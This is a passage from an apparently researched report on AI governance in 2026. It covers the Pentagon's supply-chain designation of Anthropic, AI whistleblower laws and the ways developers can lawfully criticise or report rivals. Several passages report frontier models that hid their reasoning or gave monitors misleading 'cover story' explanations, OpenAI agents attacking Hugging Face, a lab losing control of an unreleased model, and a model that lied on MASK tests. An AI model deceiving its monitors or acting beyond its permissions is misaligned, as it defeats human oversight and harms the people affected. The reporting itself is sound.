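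Investors did not seem frightened for long. A funding round announced on 12 February valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, and by May the company was worth more than twice that. The government cited Anthropic's growth as proof that it had suffered no stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company, and she was right that growth under the injunction can't show what the full measures would have done.

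The loss of military business has lasted longer. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the second designation, which it said posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The department set 30 September as its deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

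The shares were worth about $87.63 before the market opened that morning, some 10% below the previous day's close, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael can't have caused most of the fall, because the shares had already dropped from a high of $115.10 to $97.17 on the first day, before his interview.

Other officials kept using Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military itself relied on them during the Iran war, after the talks collapsed. By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted government security teams could use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's cloud service for the US government. These agencies wanted Anthropic's models and could not easily get an equivalent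 elsewhere, so a smaller developer with an ordinary model might not have recovered as well.

### Did going public help?

Publicity did not win Anthropic the contract terms it wanted. The department kept its "any lawful use" policy and found another supplier, and Michael treated Anthropic's public statements as a reason for distrust. The statements did not end the talks, though, since Michael was still hopeful on 4 March. The press published Amodei's memo about OpenAI the same day. No deal followed, but the memo may not be the reason, because the designation was already in place.

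Publicity helped Anthropic in court because it let the company claim that the government was punishing it for speaking. Had Anthropic refused in silence, it could still have argued that the department misused the law and gave it no hearing, but it could not have made that claim. The government's posts became some of Anthropic's best evidence, and Lin would have had much less to rely on if Hegseth had dropped Claude without comment.

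Amodei's disclosure has done less to change the law he complained about. The rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that objects, not whether it should be free to buy Americans' data and analyse it with AI. The Washington decision could also leave other developers worse off. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. By the Washington court's reasoning, the department might be able to designate OpenAI or Google too, if either got into a dispute with it over what its models refuse to do.

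Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

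If the ruling stands, refusing such a demand could be enough to justify the designation, even if the developer never makes the demand public. The safest course for the next developer that receives one would therefore be to accept it and tell nobody.

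## How do disclosures by employees work, and what protects them?

If a developer secretly accepted such a demand, the public could still learn of it from an employee. Employees also know about failed tests, ignored warnings and models that the company uses but has not released. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that employees may be the public's only way to find out whether a developer is keeping its voluntary safety commitments. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California's governor, named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make developers more open.

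Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a tester who finds that a model, with a little jailbreaking, is extremely helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and the tester tells the government. Unless the release broke some law, California's general whistleblower statute would not stop the company from firing the tester.

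The attack on Hugging Face raises the same problem. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned a government body. All three argue for stronger laws, and Koch runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn

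Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose shares they had already earned. Those who signed promised never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets, these terms also covered opinions. A former researcher could have broken them by pointing out that OpenAI had released a model without a system card.

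Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in shares. When the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop them from future contracts.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to commit to four things:

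1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or take away people's shares for it.
2. To give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

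The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would probably decide whether the other channels had failed. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a developer could obtain a competitor's methods by hiring its staff. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone copy it.

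In July 2024, insiders also complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. It published its whistleblowing policy that October.

### What the law protects now

OpenAI changed its terms voluntarily, and most American employers can still ask staff to sign broad agreements. A court might refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees want to risk being sued. The table lists the main laws that limit what a frontier developer can do.

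| | California Labor Code § 1102.5 | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblowing directive, as applied to the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Public and private employees | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they may report | A violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act |
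| To whom | A government agency, or someone with authority inside the company | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone with authority inside the company | The employer or a public authority, and in some cases the public |
| Remedy | A lawsuit for compensation or the job back | A lawsuit for a court order and legal fees | Compensation and temporary protection through national courts |

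SB 53 was meant to protect employees who disclose dangers that break no law, but it does so only for catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills more than 50 people. The Institute for Law & AI objected that an earlier draft would probably not protect an employee who revealed that a model gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The objection still seems to apply, because the final text also limits which kinds of harm count.

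SB 53 and California's Labor Code protect more reports together than either does alone. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a developer that ignores its framework now breaks state law. The Labor Code protects any of its California employees who report that violation, whatever their job. Before SB 53, such reports usually had no such protection.

Protecting employees only when they report a breach of company policy gives the company a reason to write a weaker policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed this out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, while the governor's experts were still drafting their advice. They recommended protecting anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That standard already applies to federal civil servants, and Illinois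 has a similar one for every employee in the state, but most frontier developers are in California.

Contractors are the clearest omission from SB 53's protections. A contractor hired to attack a model may know more about its weaknesses than most of the developer's staff. An early version of the bill covered contractors, but the final version covers only employees who work on risk.

Neither of the California laws protects an employee who takes a concern to a journalist. Speaking publicly is even riskier if it reveals trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose trade secrets without liability, but only in confidence to an official or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

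The EU's rules are broader on both points. They cover contractors, and they protect people who go public if they have already reported the breach and the authorities have failed to act in time. People can also go public straight away if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation. In November 2025 the EU opened a secure channel for reports under the AI Act, and on the act's original timetable, the directive's protection extended to such reports from August 2026.

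EU law protects whistleblowers only if they report a breach of EU law. Ignoring a serious risk may count as one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks. The bigger obstacle is that most frontier AI researchers work in the United States, where a European court could do little for someone who loses their job.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover the whole United States, but Congress has not passed it. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) says the bill was introduced because restrictive exit and confidentiality agreements discourage employees from talking to the government.

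The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They could report it to the government or inside the company. According to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and then sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

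According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill covers independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues instead attribute that coverage to a later version, which Grassley and Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version appears to protect someone who goes straight to the press.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that had asked the responsible committee to back it.

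Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and appear eager to investigate technology companies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI developers, though he was not talking about whistleblowers.

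Even a strong law helps employees only if they can show why the company acted against them. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 makes such cases easier for the employees it covers, because once they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

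### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what happened to whistleblowers in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 details. They give some results as ranges because the sources were sometimes inconclusive.

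At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted at least partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. The people with grudges still exposed real wrongdoing. But the sample can't show how often a grudge leads to a false accusation, because it includes only whistleblowers who succeeded.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to outsiders. The share who start inside may usually be higher. *Call on AI Companies*, published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the non-profit Koch founded, cites data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people for tips about financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of the people the SEC rewarded had first tried to solve the problem internally.

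Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Their employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of them, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half but helped the careers of at least 17%.

These figures are not a reliable estimate of an AI researcher's odds of being punished. Retaliation makes a better news story, so famous cases probably overrepresent it, but the sample also leaves out everyone who was too frightened to report anything. AI staff may also face retaliation that is harder to measure. One insider told AIWI that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Laws against unfair dismissal offer little help with treatment such as being left out of meetings.

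Beri and Baker recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers that would do five things:

- Pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their tip. The SEC pays 10 to 30%, and the researchers would pay more in AI unless penalties were very large.
- Protect them by banning retaliation, offering witness protection to those who receive threats, and giving visas to foreigners with evidence.
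- Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or a secure website.
- Employ enough people to read the tips. The SEC received about 25,000 in the 2024 financial year, and critics say it had only 30 to 50 people to sort them, which comes to at least 500 tips each.
- Advertise itself, and advise people who are unsure whether what they have seen breaks a rule.

Rewards might attract false tips, but Beri and Baker argue that these do harm mainly when they lead to penalties, because a wrongful fine weakens deterrence. False tips that the office dismisses waste its time but don't change the company's incentives.

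The rewards would be less effective in AI than they have been in finance. The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would pay at most $300,000, and Kokotajlo risked more than six times that. Reporting a danger that breaks no law would earn no reward, because there would be no penalty to share. For people who want to report such a danger, the office would be useful for its protection and advice.

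### What the companies promise

A developer can also offer its staff more protection than the law requires. On 31 July 2025 AIWI called on developers to publish their internal whistleblowing policies and, as a second step, how many reports they receive and what they do about them. More than 20 organisations supported the campaign, as did Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. All six developers AIWI examined said they had internal reporting channels and protected people who used them, but only OpenAI had published its policy.

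*Transformer* found that OpenAI's policy offers few specific guarantees. This matters because OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason, and those dismissed may lose valuable shares. Reports also go through the legal team, whose job includes defending the company against the people who make them.

Anthropic was about to publish its own policy in December 2025. Koch, who had not yet seen it, welcomed the decision because no scandal or regulator had forced it. He wanted to know whether Anthropic would publish figures on how it handled reports, which OpenAI had not agreed to do. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer *Transformer*'s questions about their plans. Another company, which Koch would not name, had sent AIWI a legal letter demanding that it stop campaigning among the company's employees.

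Publishing a whistleblowing policy takes little effort and reveals no technical secrets, so it is hard to see a good reason for refusing. Employees would at least learn what the company had promised them. One insider told AIWI that they knew little about their employer's procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". But a published policy doesn't protect employees if the company can ignore it, so they also need a right to enforce it in court. Only figures on past cases would show whether people who used the reporting channel kept their jobs.

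### A resignation and two dozen unnamed sources

Two disclosures from autumn 2026 bypassed these channels. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026), Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

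Coxon's evidence was what he had seen and heard at work. News reports of his posts mention no documents or test results. He posted under his own name, so colleagues could contradict him, but two senior ones at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct" that staff believed AI could kill everyone. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who had called xAI's release of Grok 4 "reckless" the year before, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried.

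Both men spoke against their employer's interest, which makes them credible about what Anthropic's staff believe. But someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think Anthropic is right to build it, as many people there apparently do.

Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about the posts, according to Huamani. Anthropic later defended its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within days, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) linked the resignation to growing alarm in Washington. Senators were discussing a law that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send in government auditors.

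Those talks were already detailed within a week of the posts, so Coxon probably did not start them. The summer's break-ins had also given senators and Amodei reasons to act, though Coxon may have made it harder for them to wait.

In late November Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' newest models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

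Her sources made more specific claims than Coxon had, but readers have less evidence to check them against. The article includes no test results and doesn't specify how many of the sources had seen the tests. Two dozen people at two companies might all be repeating what a few colleagues told them. The researcher quoted about models tricking people was predicting what would happen if models became smarter than humans, not describing a test. Still, the July break-in had already shown that OpenAI could lose control of an unreleased model.

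In the replies Axios printed, both companies said safety might slow them down, and neither denied the central claim. Anthropic added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The visible result so far is political. IBTimes UK quotes Senator Brian Schatz calling it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year to act. Schatz co-sponsors Grassley's bill, which would protect some of these sources if they took their evidence to Congress.

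California's laws would not protect any of them from retaliation for talking to Axios. An employee who worked on risk would have had a legal defence against retaliation if they had taken the same information to the state attorney general. People understandably choose a reporter instead, who can hide their names and reach the public in a day. In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. But the attorney general, unlike Axios, could have demanded the test results.

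### Can a developer that silences its staff accuse others?

A developer's rules for its own staff don't affect whether a specific charge against a rival is true. For example, Grok 4 would have had no system card in July 2025 even if OpenAI had still been enforcing its old exit terms.

The rules do affect how much a developer's own silence is worth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is hiding a serious safety problem. If staff are free to speak, someone might complain publicly with probability 0.6 if the problem exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. When nobody complains, the reader's estimate should fall to

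(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%.

Suppose staff risk losing their shares if they speak, which cuts the two probabilities to 0.1 and 0.02. When nobody complains, the estimate falls only to 0.27 / 0.956, or about 28%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a developer that silences its staff can't offer a lack of complaints as a sign of safety. It can still accuse a rival of breaking a promise, but it is in a poor position to claim that it is safer than the rival, because the public has heard only one side.

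Restrictions can also distort what the public hears about the industry. Employees who are allowed to criticise any developer except their own will publicise competitors' faults and keep quiet about their employer's, which they know best. A developer can avoid this by protecting its trade secrets without forbidding criticism, as requested in the Right to Warn letter.

Marks has criticised both xAI and the industry his own employer belongs to. If he had been free to publish only his criticism of xAI, readers could not have known whether he chose that company because it was the worst offender or because it was the only one he could safely name.

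## What may a developer lawfully say about a rival, and where can it report?

Marks criticised xAI under his own name. If a developer publishes such criticism itself, its rival can sue a rich company, and US law provides several grounds. The most familiar is defamation, which protects a company's reputation. A public figure suing for defamation generally has to prove that the statement was false and that the critic either knew this or had serious doubts about its truth. The Supreme Court set that standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures. A court would probably treat a frontier developer as a public figure in a dispute about AI safety. Trade libel covers false statements about a company's products, and the company must also prove that the statement cost it money.

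The law protects opinions, but a critic can't turn a factual claim into an opinion by adding "I think". In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies false facts. Marks's word "reckless" was probably safe, because nobody could prove it true or false. His claim that xAI had not assessed Grok 4's safety was riskier, because test records could disprove it. Even if they did, xAI would have had to prove that Marks doubted what he wrote.

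"Their model is unsafe" is risky to say because a court might take it as an opinion or as a claim that tests have found a danger. The table gives safer wording for this and two similar accusations, using facts from earlier cases.

| Risky statement | Statement the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| "Their model is unsafe." | "In results xAI published in August 2025, Grok Code Fast 1 lied in 71.9% of cases on MASK, a test that gives models a reason to lie. xAI's own framework set a limit of 50%." |
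| "They skipped safety testing." | "On 15 July 2025, six days after launching Grok 4, xAI had not published a system card for it." |
| "They can't control their AI." | "OpenAI says it learned of its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face." |

The dated statements stay true even if the rival later fixes the problem, and they are also narrower. MASK measures lying in role-play, so a high score doesn't show that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

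A critic has to prove more in Europe. In England, the person who made a statement must prove it was true, although a company can sue only if the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss. In Germany, a business that publishes damaging facts about a competitor must be able to prove them. A developer that honestly relied on evidence it can't produce in court could therefore win in California but lose in Munich over the same statement.

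### When criticism becomes advertising

The federal Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor that misrepresents either company's products in "commercial advertising or promotion". The company doesn't have to prove that the competitor knew the claim was false, and even a literally true claim can break the law if it misleads customers. Because this rule covers only advertising and promotion, a developer's legal risk depends heavily on where it publishes its criticism.

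ONY, which made a drug for the lungs of premature babies, sued over a journal article reporting that fewer babies died on a competitor's drug. The competitor had sponsored the research, and ONY argued that the article left out important data. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled against ONY, holding that other scientists should settle an open scientific question if the underlying data aren't fraudulent.

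A year later, another appeals court upheld a verdict against PlastiPure, which had claimed in a sales brochure that Eastman Chemical's plastic released chemicals that act like oestrogen. Because PlastiPure made the claim to customers while promoting an alternative, the company could not defend it by pointing to the scientific debate.

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 look more like the journal article, provided that Anthropic publishes its methods. If its sales staff used the results to persuade a bank to buy Claude instead, Anthropic would be closer to PlastiPure's position. EU rules on comparative advertising are stricter still, because they require an objective comparison of relevant features that customers can verify and forbid denigrating a competitor.

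A developer that calls its own model safer takes on another risk in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule doesn't cover claims about a rival's model, but it could apply to a comparison such as "our safeguards are stronger than theirs", which is also a claim about the developer's own model.

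### Evidence a developer may not use

People who have worked for a rival may know where to find evidence that it was careless. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, so researchers move freely between developers, but they still have to keep their former employer's secrets. A new hire can describe their general experience, but if they bring the old employer's test logs, the new employer could be liable for using or publishing them.

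In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of inducing a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal trade secrets. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. Hiring people who might know secrets was not enough to support the claim. If OpenAI had published an internal xAI safety report, xAI could have shown use much more easily.

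EU law protects someone who reveals a trade secret to expose misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they acted to protect the general public interest. US trade-secret law has no such exception, so an American developer would normally be safer asking a regulator to demand the report, or leaving the employee to use the whistleblower protections.

Testing a rival's model avoids the problem of secrets but is subject to the rival's terms of service, which commonly forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competing one. A safety test has a different purpose, but the tester could learn something useful for its own models, and the rival may not trust the tester to ignore it. If a tester breaks the terms, the rival can cut off its access, as Anthropic largely did to OpenAI in 2025, and sue for breach of contract.

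Courts don't always enforce terms that restrict criticism. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, a software company, from telling customers that they needed its permission to publish reviews. Still, a developer that wants to test a competitor regularly would do better to get written permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### What rivals may tell each other privately

A developer that tells only its rival about a fault can't defame it, because defamation requires the critic to tell a third party. Offering to stay silent in return for money could be extortion. Private conversations between competitors also raise antitrust problems if they go beyond the fault.

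Competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing to limit what they sell, even when they do it for safety. An American engineers' association forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training, or to stop doing business with xAI until it published a system card, would therefore carry legal risk. Each company could do either alone, and they could jointly ask Congress for a law requiring a pause.

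Sharing information about a danger is easier to justify, since the companies can keep competing. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. A warning about a jailbreak that works on several models would fit that description, unless it included prices or unannounced release dates. In the EU, a company can break competition law merely by receiving such details from a competitor without objecting.

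Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have a formal agreement that lets them share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute found few details about how the companies use the agreement. The agreement also doesn't cover most of what rivals publicly accuse each other of, such as releasing a model without a system card.

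### Complaining to the government

US law gives companies more freedom when they complain to officials than when they talk to customers. In the 1950s a group of railroads paid for a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, hoping for laws that would hurt it. Their publicists made some of the material look like the work of independent groups. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the campaign did not break antitrust law, because the railroads were trying to influence government. That ruling and a later case created the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

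The doctrine doesn't protect a sham, in which a company uses the official process itself to harm a competitor and doesn't care about the result. In 1993, the Supreme Court set out a two-part test for lawsuits. A lawsuit is a sham only if it is so baseless that no reasonable person could expect to win, and if the company was trying to hurt a competitor through the process. Courts consider the second part only if the first is met. Under this test, a developer with good evidence may report a rival even if it hopes to gain customers. A developer that repeatedly files complaints without evidence, forcing the rival's staff to spend months answering them, could lose the protection.

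American antitrust immunity for petitioning the government doesn't cover everything a company says in the process. California also generally protects complaints to officials from defamation claims, but not knowingly false reports to law enforcement or, normally, accusations repeated to journalists. The EU has no exact equivalent of the American immunity. In 2012 its highest court upheld a finding that the drug company AstraZeneca had abused its dominant position partly by misleading patent offices.

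### OpenAI's letters about Musk

On 6 April 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to investigate Elon Musk and his associates. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accused Musk and his associates of "improper and anti-competitive behavior". According to The Financial News' *OpenAI asks state attorneys general to investigate Elon Musk* (2026), which relayed CNBC's report, Kwon alleged that Musk was coordinating attacks on OpenAI with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Kwon cited a New Yorker article, published the same day, about investigators who had been tracking Sam Altman's flights and collecting damaging claims about him.

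The letters were mainly about control of OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, had sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and the trial was three weeks away. OpenAI had made commitments to both attorneys general in October 2025 so that they would not oppose its restructuring. Kwon argued that Musk's lawsuit threatened those agreements, which gave the attorneys general a reason to care about a dispute between competitors.

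Kwon made two claims about safety in the letters. He wrote that OpenAI's competitors "spurn any responsibility for safety", which is too vague to investigate. He also cited findings that xAI had let Grok produce sexualised deepfakes of women and minors to attract users before a share sale. California could investigate that charge, but it had already been investigating Grok's images since January, so the letter gave the state little reason to do anything new.

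The California attorney general's office told the Sacramento Bee that it was reviewing OpenAI's letter. Spokespeople for Musk and Meta did not immediately respond, Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*. Delaware's attorney general and Musk's lawyer did not immediately reply to Bloomberg, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*. Neither state is known to have opened the investigation that OpenAI requested. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

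Musk had made a similar request a year earlier, when he asked California to join his lawsuit against OpenAI. The attorney general's office declined because it did not see how the suit served the public interest, as Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The state thus had reason to be wary of both men's requests.

On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk replied that nobody had ruled on whether his accusations were true and promised to appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He was right about the ruling. OpenAI would have struggled to show that the suit was a sham, because the judge had thought the claims strong enough for a trial. The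 alleged surveillance of Altman is a separate matter, because following someone's flights isn't a petition to government.

### Where to send a report

The table covers the main official channels open to a company that wants to report a rival.

| Channel | Who may file | Subject | Confidentiality | Must officials act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's Office of Emergency Services, under SB 53 | Frontier developers and members of the public | Critical safety incidents | Exempt from public-records requests, but officials may share reports within government | They must review developers' reports and may review the public's |
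| National market surveillance authorities, under Article 85 of the EU AI Act | Any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach | Breaches of the act | Officials must protect trade secrets; the article does not promise anonymity | They must take complaints into account, but need not open a case |
| The EU's AI Office, under Article 89 | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | Breaches by the model's developer | Officials must protect trade secrets; the article does not promise anonymity | The article sets no duty to investigate |
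| State attorneys general | Anyone | Breaches of state law, including deceptive claims to consumers | Varies by state | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Unfair or deceptive business practices | The FTC does not normally publish a complainant's name | No |

A report to California must include the date of the incident, a short description and the reasons it counts as critical, and must state whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the online form, which the office describes as confidential.

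SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports "submitted by frontier developers", and the text doesn't limit this to reports about their own models. If Anthropic reported an incident at OpenAI, the office might have to review it, while it could ignore the same report from a university. The drafters may not have intended this. The law also requires only a review, which is much less than an investigation.

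The channel's bigger weakness is its narrow definition of an incident, which left out the attack on Hugging Face. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies nine examples from safety-critical industries and lists how to treat near misses among the main design choices. California's developers don't have to report most near misses. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents, but must anonymise them, so a rival's report won't warn customers about a particular model.

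California's attorney general is the better choice for reporting a missing system card or a broken safety framework, since only that office can enforce SB 53's penalties. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office invites anyone with information about the Hugging Face attack or similar risks to report it through its website.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report their own safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York's attorney general can choose whether to sue developers that break the law. Until the Act takes effect, a rival with evidence of deceptive safety claims can complain to the attorney general under New York's consumer-protection laws.

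In Europe, a rival can complain about a developer under Article 85, but probably not under Article 89. Article 89 is meant for customers, such as a company that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model, and a rival with its own model would have to argue that it counts as one. An Article 89 complaint must name a contact at the developer, set out the facts and identify the rule that the developer allegedly broke. Under Article 85, the rival could complain about the developer's chatbot. When one company makes both the chatbot and the model underneath, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, so it could take up the complaint.

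Consumer-protection authorities have the broadest reach, because they don't need a law about AI to act. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI on subjects including its advertising, its use of health data and its models' tendency to flatter users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). A senior official told Reuters that the FTC is investigating several AI companies (*California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*).

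These authorities also act on public information. On 4 August, less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, "based on facts already in the public record", and asked it to preserve its documents. A developer whose evidence is already public may gain little by filing a complaint, but a complaint is valuable when publishing the evidence would show attackers a vulnerability or expose a customer's private data.

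### Legal pressure on critics

Developers have also used the courts to question their critics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. They included the Midas Project, which had also criticised xAI, and Encode, which helped promote SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his door during dinner and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill.

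Kwon publicly explained that several groups had begun to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after Musk sued, and that the company wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working with Musk. Encode had also filed a brief in the case that supported Musk's position. Encode and the Midas Project denied taking his money.

OpenAI suspected a competitor of organising its critics, so it was fair to ask about funding. The request for messages about SB 53 is harder to defend, because a California transparency bill had little to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Joshua Achiam, who then led mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

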